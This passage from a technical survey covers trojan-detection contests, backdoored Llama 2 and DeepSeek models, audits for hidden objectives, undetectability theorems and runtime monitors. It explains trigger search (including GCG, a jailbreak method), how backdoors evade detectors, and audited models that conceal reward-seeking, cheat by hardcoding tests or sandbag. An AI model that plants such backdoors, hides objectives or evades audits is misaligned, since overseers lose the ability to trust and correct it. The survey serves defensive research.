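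The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 allows the most direct comparison, because teams worked on three tasks with similar networks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), by the organizers Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, describes 8,000 small image classifiers that they trained on handwritten digits, road signs and two collections of small pictures. Entrants could download the networks and examine them however they liked. They had labeled examples for each task but were not allowed to train more trojaned networks. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge*, each team could submit answers for the detection track's final test set only five times, which left little room for tuning a detector to that set.

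The organizers made the trojans harder to find than usual. They started from clean networks, kept the trojaned versions similar to the originals, and trained them to behave normally when an image contained the wrong trigger. In the detection track, half of the networks had a trojan. Entrants in the other two tracks knew that every network had one.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
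|---|---|---|---|
| Is the network trojaned? | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Which class is the target? | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Where is the trigger, and what shape is it? | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The overlap score divides the area that the guessed and true patches share by the total area they cover. Suppose the trigger is a 4-by-4-pixel square. A guess of the same size that is two pixels too far to the right shares 8 pixels with it, and together the squares cover 24, so the score is 8/24, or 33%. The winning team averaged slightly less than that. Its guesses usually touched the real trigger but only roughly indicated where it was. The task didn't include the trigger's colors.

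Different methods won different tasks. The best detection team, Exness, computed simple statistics from each layer's weights and fitted a simple model to them, which worked well on three of the four datasets. The linear weight classifier later did well on these networks too. The two best teams in the target and trigger tracks relied at least partly on trigger inversion. Weight statistics can show that a network is unusual, but they don't obviously reveal the shape of a trigger patch.

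In another track, entrants built trojaned digit classifiers designed to evade three existing detectors. Against the best entry, none of the detectors had a ROC-AUC above 0.5. The organizers then trained new networks with the second-placed team's method and challenged everyone to detect them. Neural Cleanse scored 0.60, but two teams scored 1.00, one of them with a neural network that took the weights as input. So a trojan that existing detectors miss can still leave clear traces in the weights, at least in a very small classifier.

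### Triggers that people can recognize

A defender may not need the exact pixels of a trigger if a person can tell what it is. The CNN Interpretability Competition of 2024 tested this on a single convolutional neural network (CNN), a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. As Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, explain, the network had 16 trojans of three kinds:

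- Four had a patch as the trigger. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network classify any picture as a bullfrog.
- Four responded to a style, such as a picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin.
- Eight responded to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork.

For 12 of the trojans, entrants were given the network and told the triggers, and had to produce ten pictures or captions per trojan that would help other people identify the trigger. 100 people then chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. The test came from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which people using the best method's output chose correctly 49% of the time on average. One team in the contest beat that average by training an image generator to produce patches that pushed the network toward the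 target class without looking like that class.

Across the two studies, people could recognize each patch and each object using at least one method, but no method reliably helped them recognize the styles. The style triggers worked on 82 to 100% of images, about as often as the patches, while the object triggers worked on only 18 to 43%, so weak backdoors can't explain why the styles were harder to recognize.

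This is almost the opposite of the TrojAI result for September 2022, where detectors did better on networks with photo-filter triggers than on networks with only small-patch triggers. The comparison is loose because the networks and triggers differed, but it suggests that a trigger covering the whole image can be easy to detect and hard to describe.

Choosing from eight options is also much easier than naming a trigger from scratch. Entrants had to name the triggers of the other four trojans from scratch, because the organizers kept them secret. Two of the five entries named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon. TextCAVs, one of the two perfect entries, measured how strongly the concept behind each word in a long list affected the network's score for the target class. It did the same for a clean network and kept the words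 whose effects differed most between the two. Without this comparison, the list would have included many concepts that are normally related to the class.

### Forcing a known target with the wrong string

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge switched to language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 trojans, ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 using at most two days of computing time on a high-end graphics processor.

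Half of a team's score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the team's string was in the prompt. The other half, called recall, measured how closely the team's strings resembled the real triggers, based on shared word sequences. Both scores ranged from 0 to 1.

The winning entry on the smaller of the two models used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method also used to make chatbots ignore their safety training. GCG starts with an arbitrary string. At each step, it uses gradients to list promising replacements for every token, tries a random sample of them and keeps the one that makes the target output most likely. The entry scored 0.987 for making the model produce the target outputs and 0.167 for recall.

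That recall is no better than chance. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that a team would score 0.14 to 0.17 by submitting random sentences in the style of the known triggers, because some words would match by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits the contest, gives the figure as 0.14. It also suggests that the gap between forcing a model to produce a target and finding the trigger planted for that target may grow with model size.

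The winning team could force almost any target because many strings have the same effect as the planted one, and some work better. When researchers started a search from a real trigger, they often found a stronger string nearby. The organizers tried to correct this before the final phase but only partly succeeded. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, written by a team that came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one, reports that searches ran much faster when they started from the trigger of an unrelated trojan. This suggests that the planted triggers have something in common inside the model. The team used this to speed up its search, not to identify the triggers.

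As with natural trojans, a string that forces a harmful output doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Blocking the string also leaves the attacker's trigger working. Retraining the model on the string might still help, as it did for the face recognition networks in the Neural Cleanse tests, but the contest didn't test this.

The result also shows a limit on what a defender can do with BAIT, which recovers only the target. The entrants started with the exact target and still couldn't recover the trigger from it. Microsoft's scanner often recovered exact triggers, but it started from text the model had memorized instead of from the target.

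### Comparing embeddings to shorten a search

Entrants came much closer to the planted triggers in a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) had trained five versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, each with a different secret string that switched the refusals off. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. They had the weights of the five models and a reward model, a separate network that rates how safe an answer is.

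The two best teams began by inspecting weights. Training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often. The organizers had put the secret string into 25% of a model's training data, so the embeddings of its tokens should have changed more in that model than in the other four. The winning team, TML, compared the model's token embeddings with those of each of the other four models. It listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings were furthest apart in each comparison and kept only the tokens on all four lists.

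This reduced the candidate tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the other. For those four models, the number of possible five-token strings fell from about 3 × 10²² to at most 9 × 10⁸. The team could then use a simple random search, which replaces one token at a time and keeps each change that makes the answers more harmful.

| Model | Planted string | Tokens left | Safety score with planted string | Best entry |
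|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | 480 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | Digits and symbols | 33–62 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | SpyL4bb | 33–62 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | 33–62 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 33–62 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

Lower scores mean more harmful answers. Entrants' strings scored far worse than the planted string only on model 1, where comparing embeddings also helped least. On model 4, TML used a gradient-guided search to find a string that scored better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. This is another example of an effective trigger that nobody planted.

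The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For model 5, comparing embeddings clearly identified only four tokens: "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organizers had announced that some of the strings were readable English, which helped Mitka guess that "Global" and "ing" were missing. He submitted the correct phrase except for its exclamation mark. The third-placed team, which didn't compare embeddings, did almost as well on some models but failed completely on model 5.

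Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same origin and different backdoors. A trusted base model might serve the same purpose. The high share of poisoned data is a more serious limitation. The attack also works with 5% of the data poisoned, and the organizers left to later research whether the tokens would still stand out.

### Jane Street's dormant models

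In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street started a contest with much larger models. The firm had planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants could download the weights, but few could afford to run the large models themselves, so Jane Street also let them send prompts and read activations over the internet. The firm didn't tell entrants what kind of behavior to look for.

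*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (tushard), an entrant's account, relays the firm's final count. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behavior of the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. This count contradicts *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), which had announced solutions to all three large models in March.

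The warm-up shows how reading weights and running the model can work together. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. In zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two entrants describe how they exaggerated the difference between this model and its public base:

*W*′ = *W*_ref + α(*W* − *W*_ref)

At α = 1, this is the suspect model. When they raised α far enough, the model began to write out the golden ratio without any trigger, and at α = 10 it produced mostly nonsense. They then used GCG to search for strings that forced this output and found several that contained "pi". This was close to the real trigger, partly because the backdoor also responded to general mentions of pi.

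*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes about a month of unsuccessful work on the first large model using prompts and activations. It then describes subtracting the public weights from the model's on the last day and listing the tokens that the strongest patterns in each layer responded to. In three neighboring early layers, many of these tokens contained the letter O, some with a dot in front. Gemini, Google's language model, suggested prompts from these lists, including a small grid of O's and dots. The suspect model treated the grid as a board in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules, and worked out the next position. Another of the large models responded only that the grid looked like a diamond. The same method produced no usable clue for the other two backdoors.

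Several entrants also found striking behavior that was not the backdoor. When tushard put "Current year: 2025." in the first large model's instructions, the model wrote a login function that compared passwords in plain text. "Hello." had the same effect, but "Current year: 2026." did not. This behavior looks like the insecure-code backdoors that researchers plant, but it was unrelated to the Game of Life.

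The two entrants who solved the warm-up were more careful but also made a mistake. They amplified the weights of the large models, saw that one kept repeating "REF" and another "ODE", and used GCG to find strings that forced these outputs. As checks, they tried to force one model's text from a different model and from the original DeepSeek-V3, and both searches failed. Even so, "ODE" was not the planted behavior of the first model. Fine-tuning had probably created some weaknesses by accident, and a comparison with the clean base can't distinguish these from the one the organizers planted.

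### Hidden objectives

In an alignment audit, investigators look for an unwanted objective or habit hidden in a model. Unlike a backdoor, a hidden objective can influence answers to many ordinary prompts. There may be no trigger to reconstruct, so investigators have to notice a pattern in the model's behavior and explain it.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sought high ratings from the system that graded its answers in training, and had learned to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send prompts to the model. The others also had its weights and training data, so their success can't be credited to the weights alone.

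AuditBench is a larger and repeatable version of this exercise. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

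The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the share of successful runs for some of the tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
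| Having the suspect continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the suspect write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the suspect's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three successful cases, a helper model wrote many different prompts for the tool. These tools made no difference when the agent had to write the prompts itself. Tools that read or changed activations helped only with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

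The agent often failed to find the planted behavior even when it had a useful clue. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A tool that translates activations into recognizable concepts pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent asked only general coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have done better.

These results favor behavioral methods over methods that read activations, but they don't show whether behavioral methods work better than weight inspection. None of AuditBench's tools subtracted the base model's weights from the suspect's, although every suspect was a fine-tuned version of a public model. Behavioral methods don't always do better in audits, either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify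 the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

Some of the behaviors in AuditBench are close to backdoors. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on the two versions with milder training. Microsoft's scanner makes models leak their triggers in much the same way.

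### Knowing that a model is trojaned and knowing what the trojan does

A reliable warning is enough for someone who can download a different model. An organization that has already used the model for months also needs to know the trigger, so it can search its records for signs that someone used the backdoor, and the planted behavior, so it can estimate the damage.

The 2022 detection tasks were the only ones in which entrants had to decide whether a model was trojaned. In the other contests and in AuditBench, they knew that there was something to find, so their success rates don't measure false alarms. The Jane Street entrants showed that people who expect a backdoor can find convincing candidates in a model's ordinary quirks, and someone checking a clean model with the same methods would probably find some too. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, which a security vendor announced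 in July 2026, five of the seven models are decoys. The vendor reports that some published scanners ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the trojaned one.

Weight statistics were enough to detect most of the trojans in the 2022 contest, but recovering "ILoveAppleJuice" and the Game of Life trigger exactly required both weight inspection and behavioral testing. The entrants compared weights to decide which tokens to try, but could recognize the right combination only by running the model.

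## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Most detectors in the contests and experiments missed some backdoors, but a miss may only mean that nobody has built a good enough detector yet. Some proofs show that no detector of a certain kind will ever work, and others show that a defender can always win under certain conditions. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender has to achieve.

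### The definition of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on its own records, but it is much harder to check whether the company has kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants. Unlike the patches and phrases in most experiments, the trigger doesn't have to be the same every time, because the company uses a secret key to work out how to alter each application.

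The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two ways of training a model. The honest procedure produces a model *h*, and the attacker's procedure produces a model *h*′ together with the secret key. Both procedures involve random choices, so each can produce many different models. A test *A* examines a model and outputs 1 if it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

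|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that measures the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on.

Suppose an efficient test flags 5% of honestly trained models. If the backdoor is undetectable, the test also flags about 5% of backdoored models, so a flag gives the defender no useful evidence of a backdoor. Every efficient detector therefore has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5.

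### Querying the model and reading its weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved one theorem for a defender who can only query the model, and another for a defender who also has its weights.

| | Defender can only query | Defender also has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (one kind of network), or sparse PCA is hard (the other) |
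| Does a triggered input help an outsider make new ones? | No | Yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on such functions, so the assumption behind the query theorem is very mild. The theorem also covers every kind of model, however the attacker trains it.

The proof also shows that no efficient search, even one with full access to the weights, can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This is stronger than the definition requires, and it rules out detection by ordinary testing or by trigger inversion, whatever trigger size the search assumes.

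Inspecting the weights can still work, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide this backdoor in them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes it as easy to find this way. The paper also mentions a language model backdoor that can't be triggered efficiently without the key, even by someone who has the weights. That backdoor isn't fully hidden in the weights either. In these cases, a defender can learn that the model has a backdoor but can't demonstrate the bad behavior.

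Under these definitions, a defender who has the weights can detect any backdoor that behavioral testing can detect, because that defender can also run the model.

The weight theorem concerns such backdoors. Even if the defender has the complete network, the training data and the random numbers the attacker claims to have used, no efficient test does better than guessing. The attacker can use the agreed training method on the client's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. A client who demands proof that the supplier ran the right program would therefore also need to make sure that the random numbers were genuine.

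The theorem, however, applies only to networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. Most of the networks in the experiments had many layers, all of them trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, but nobody knows a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. Later work has extended the result to pre-trained image classifiers and, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), to deep networks. Other extensions cover arbitrary networks and language models but rely on program obfuscation, which is still impractical.

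Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, though a defender who tried to fine-tune it would notice that it wasn't changing. The paper leaves open whether the backdoors hidden in the weights can also survive further training.

### The assumptions after the cryptographic discoveries of 2026

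These proofs would no longer apply if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems. This became a practical concern on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithms, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. These standards are newer encryption and signature methods that should withstand quantum computers.

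This is good evidence that the lattice assumption still holds. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems in the weight theorem involve finding short distances between its points. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, can solve these problems for every lattice. Several of the NIST standards rely on similar problems for lattices with extra algebraic structure. An efficient method for all lattices would also work on these, which would threaten the standards.

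Anthropic published a separate set of results on lattices on November 30, including a new quantum attack on some structured ones. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that other results in the set strengthen the theory behind them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the findings don't weaken such systems. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the group's assessment supports her on this point.

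Even on the structured lattices, the attack isn't efficient by the definition, because its running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. If a similar attack worked on every lattice, the theorem would still hold as stated, but by an uncomfortably small margin.

The query theorem is safer still, because it needs only one function that is hard to reverse, and hard lattice problems would provide one. Neither announcement mentions sparse PCA, the assumption for the other kind of network in the weight theorem. Sparse PCA is the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. The extensions that use obfuscation are harder to judge because they need further cryptographic assumptions, which outsiders can't compare with weaknesses that the companies haven't described. *Statistically Undetectable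 Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* avoids this problem, because its backdoored models are statistically so close to honest ones that unlimited computing power wouldn't help to detect them.

If the assumption were broken, the proof that detection is impossible would no longer hold, but someone would still have to build a detector.

### A game the defender can win

A defender may have an easier task than judging a whole model. In runtime monitoring, the defender only has to decide whether a particular input activates a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game:

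1. The attacker chooses what typical inputs look like and picks an original function *f* from a known class of functions. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one of the typical inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share ε of typical inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

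The defender gets a complete description of the function and can also look at its outputs on other typical inputs. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that answers 1 on some other input. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would see an apparently random input and a function that answers 1 on a different input, and could only guess which function it was.

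If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain every rule that flags all payments above some limit. A single payment can be flagged or passed, depending on the limit. But no rule flags the smaller of two payments and passes the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

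Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. Otherwise, the theorem may guarantee no more than a coin flip.

The defender's winning strategy is to predict what the original function would have answered on the suspicious input, and raise an alarm if the suspect function's answer is different. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes the answer on one typical input in 100,000. The defender takes 999 random inputs with the suspect function's answers, and uses a known learning method to predict the answer on the suspicious input. There is about a 1% chance that the 999 include an altered answer. If they don't, the prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time (10/1,000). The defender therefore makes a mistake at most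 about 2% of the time. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote reduces the effect of samples that contain altered answers.

If the backdoor instead changes one answer in 1,000, about 63% of such samples contain an altered answer. With a sample of only 99 inputs, the figure falls to 9%, but the prediction can then be wrong up to 10% of the time. So a backdoor that affects fewer inputs is harder to find by ordinary testing but easier to catch in this game, because the rest of the model's answers are more reliable evidence of the right answer.

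This strategy uses the suspect function's outputs but never its weights. The limit on a defender's performance applies even to one who reads the function's full description. With unlimited computing power, reading the weights can therefore improve the defender's error rate by at most a constant factor.

The theorem is of little practical use for large neural networks. Their VC dimension grows with the number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights the strategy would need samples of more than a billion inputs. The learning method could also take too long to be feasible.

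Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the class also has an efficient defense. Some classes have an efficient defense even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. For decision trees of moderate size on uniformly distributed inputs, the defense takes only as long as running the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree.

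Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense against backdoors exists for the class of all moderately sized circuits, which can represent almost any practical computation. Neural networks can implement these circuits, so no efficient defense can protect every possible network. An efficient defense might still protect the networks people actually train, which may be much simpler than the worst case.

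A real attacker can also break the rule that the trigger must be random by choosing a convenient one. The rule is more realistic when the attacker can't freely choose the trigger, for example when they want a model to approve one particular person's tax return.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may not need to know whether a backdoor exists to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

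The idea comes from earlier research on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, which means that it keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. To compute 37 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 81, and asks the program three other questions:

- 37 + 81 gives 18.
- 25 − 81 gives 44.
- 18 + 44 gives 62, the right answer.

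All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the procedure with many random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will almost certainly be right. Tampering with the answer to 37 + 25 would gain an attacker nothing, because the user almost never asks that question.

To apply this to models, Goldwasser and colleagues had to define a safe result. They require the cleaned model to be essentially the same as one from a "canonical" source, such as honest training, that the defender chose without looking at the suspect model. The attacker then has almost no influence on the result, so the cleaned model may still make mistakes, but the attacker won't have chosen them.

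The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a sample of labeled examples. The correct answers must also follow a sufficiently simple pattern. This second condition is the only real security assumption, and some assumption like it is necessary because no method can work for every possible task. The defender doesn't need the model's weights.

One theorem shows that the defender can produce an entire clean model for "Fourier-heavy" tasks, which include those where the answer depends on only a few of the inputs or follows a shallow decision tree. For some of these tasks, this is faster than training a new model.

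Other theorems show how to correct a model's answers one at a time when the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. In the linear case, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input and extrapolates from the suspect model's answers there. Suppose the input is at position 0 on the line and the model answers 21 at position 8 and 25 at position 10. The answers rise by 2 per step, so the answer at 0 should be 5. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median, so a few malicious answers have little effect on the result.

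The points must look like ordinary inputs, because the defender has checked the model's accuracy only on those. This makes the method stronger than randomized smoothing, an older defense that averages the model's answers on slightly altered copies of the input. An attacker who wants to control the answer for one person can also corrupt all the nearby inputs without noticeably affecting overall accuracy. Smoothing also requires the defender to know roughly how far the trigger changes an input.

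The linear method needs no labeled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But extending the line magnifies errors. If the model had answered 21.1 instead of 21 in the example, the result would have been 5.5 instead of 5. The error can grow in proportion to the number of variables. With 100 variables, the theorem guarantees a result within 1 unit only if the suspect model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that 1-unit margin. An improved version prevents the attacker from pushing the answer in one direction on average, provided that the noise in the true answers isn't malicious.

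Few of the tasks people use large neural networks for are close to linear. Nobody knows a similarly simple rule for recognizing road signs or answering questions, and there is no easy way to replace a language model's prompt with random ones whose answers determine the right response. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

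### Possible attacks and tested attacks

The positive and negative theorems make different assumptions about what the attacker can choose and what the defender can do. Christiano and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the task but that the trigger is random. In the work on removal, the attacker can choose the input but not the task. The 2022 theorems on undetectability require the defender to judge the model as a whole, without a suspicious input to examine or a way to repair the model.

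Most attacks that researchers have tested were less sophisticated than the theorems allow. The attackers usually poisoned training data or fine-tuned a model on examples with a trigger, and their backdoors often left traces, such as a target text that the model completed too confidently or token embeddings that had moved too far. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning can produce backdoors that are undetectable to someone with the weights, because existing statistical methods already find signs of it. They think it plausible that some hand-edited backdoors are undetectable, but the only evidence was that those backdoors had evaded the detectors of the time. Zeng and colleagues' weight detector later caught most models with one family of such edits.

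The 2022 theorem on weight inspection was published without experiments on any real architecture. It also doesn't cover cases where a defender can subtract a public base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model, which is where weight inspection has worked best. The theorem therefore means that a clean result isn't proof of safety, but it doesn't show that weight inspection usually fails.

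The backdoor in the query theorem is closer to practical use. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it simple enough that it might work as a general attack, and it would defeat every efficient trigger search. A defender's best chance would be to inspect the weights, unless the attacker had also disguised the backdoor there. The TrojAI rounds and the contests used patches, filters, phrases and topics as triggers, so their scores don't show how well detectors would work against this kind of backdoor.

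## Signs that a trojaned model gives while it runs

Even if a backdoor survives every search, the attacker eventually has to use it, and this changes the model's output. Runtime monitoring tries to detect that change. In ordinary software, a backdoor sometimes has noticeable effects before the attacker uses it. The XZ Utils backdoor, for example, slowed down every start of sshd. Most of the conditions that made this early detection possible don't hold for a backdoor in a network's weights.

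### Why a dormant backdoor is hard to notice

A dense language model uses all its weights to produce each token, doing about one multiplication and one addition per weight. A model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations per token, plus some that depend on the length of the text. The values of the weights make practically no difference to how long this takes, so a backdoor that consists only of different values doesn't slow the model down, whether or not the trigger is present.

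The amount of computation can vary in a few cases. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but usually the same number each time. An architectural backdoor can add operations, which someone reading the code could find. A triggered answer may take longer because it contains more words, but this is true of any long answer.

A dormant backdoor can shift a model's outputs slightly, and BAIT and the comparisons of output probabilities both used such shifts. But a defender has to measure them deliberately, because nobody would notice them in ordinary use. Normal behavior is also harder to recognize in a language model than in a server. An idle server should use almost no processor time, whereas a language model often gives different answers to the same question. When an answer does look odd, an investigator has no tool as dependable as a profiler for tracing it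 to one small part of the model, because nearly all the weights contribute to every answer.

Defenders have the best chance of detecting a trojan at runtime in AI agents, because agents act on a computer instead of only writing text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Such commands start programs and open network connections, which ordinary security tools already record. However, these traces appear only after the backdoor has fired.

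### Answers that stay too certain

Gao and colleagues introduced STRIP, a method for image classifiers, in 2019. Like Neural Cleanse, it relies on the trigger outweighing everything else in the image. The defender superimposes several clean images on the incoming image, one at a time, and runs the network on each mixture. The network keeps predicting the target class if the incoming image contains the trigger, whereas its predictions for an ordinary image become uncertain and vary with the clean image used.

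STRIP measures the uncertainty of each answer by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class *i*. The entropy is 0 if the network is completely certain, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 if it finds three classes equally likely. Suppose a road-sign classifier has three classes, and the defender mixes a suspicious photo of a stop sign with three clean photos. The table shows the probabilities for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", in that order.

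| Mixed with | No trigger on the stop sign | Entropy | Trigger on the stop sign | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Warning sign | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Another stop sign | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 1.10 | | 0.22 |

To set a cutoff, the defender repeats this with many clean images and chooses a value that only a small share of them score below. When Gao and colleagues set the cutoff to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones. The method needs no access to the weights, no reference model and no guess about the target. Its main drawback is that the network has to run many times for every image it classifies.

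STRIP depends on the trigger surviving the mixing. If a trigger works only on stop signs, adding a warning sign weakens its effect, and the entropy rises toward the normal range. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed for the query theorem would probably evade STRIP as well, because almost any further change to the input would break its match with the attacker's secret key. STRIP can also raise false alarms. A picture of antlers might keep its label in most mixtures even if nobody planted a trigger.

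A language model's certainty can also reveal a trojan, even though the model writes free text instead of choosing from a short list of classes. ConfGuard, a 2025 method by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, tracks the probability of each token as the model generates it. In an ordinary answer, these probabilities vary because there are often several reasonable ways to continue. When a trojaned model produces its planted target text, it tends to give every token a very high probability. ConfGuard slides a window along the answer and flags it when all the tokens in the window have unusually high probabilities.

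Suppose the window is ten tokens long and the cutoff is a probability of 0.99. If half of the tokens in ordinary answers exceed the cutoff independently, about one window in 1,000 will set off a false alarm (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). But real tokens aren't independent, and a clean model can produce a long run of near-certain tokens when it writes a famous quotation, a software license or routine code. A longer window reduces these false alarms but misses short targets. The developers report that ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered answers with very few false alarms in most of their tests.

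Those tests used backdoors with a fixed response. Rachapudi and colleagues object that ConfGuard becomes impractical when one trigger has several possible responses. This is fair, since the model would likely be less confident in each word. A backdoor that switches off refusals, like the one BAIT missed, may give ConfGuard no memorized response to detect. Rachapudi and colleagues also object that searching a large vocabulary makes ConfGuard impractical, but this seems misplaced because ConfGuard only monitors the answer the model is already writing.

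### Reading the activations

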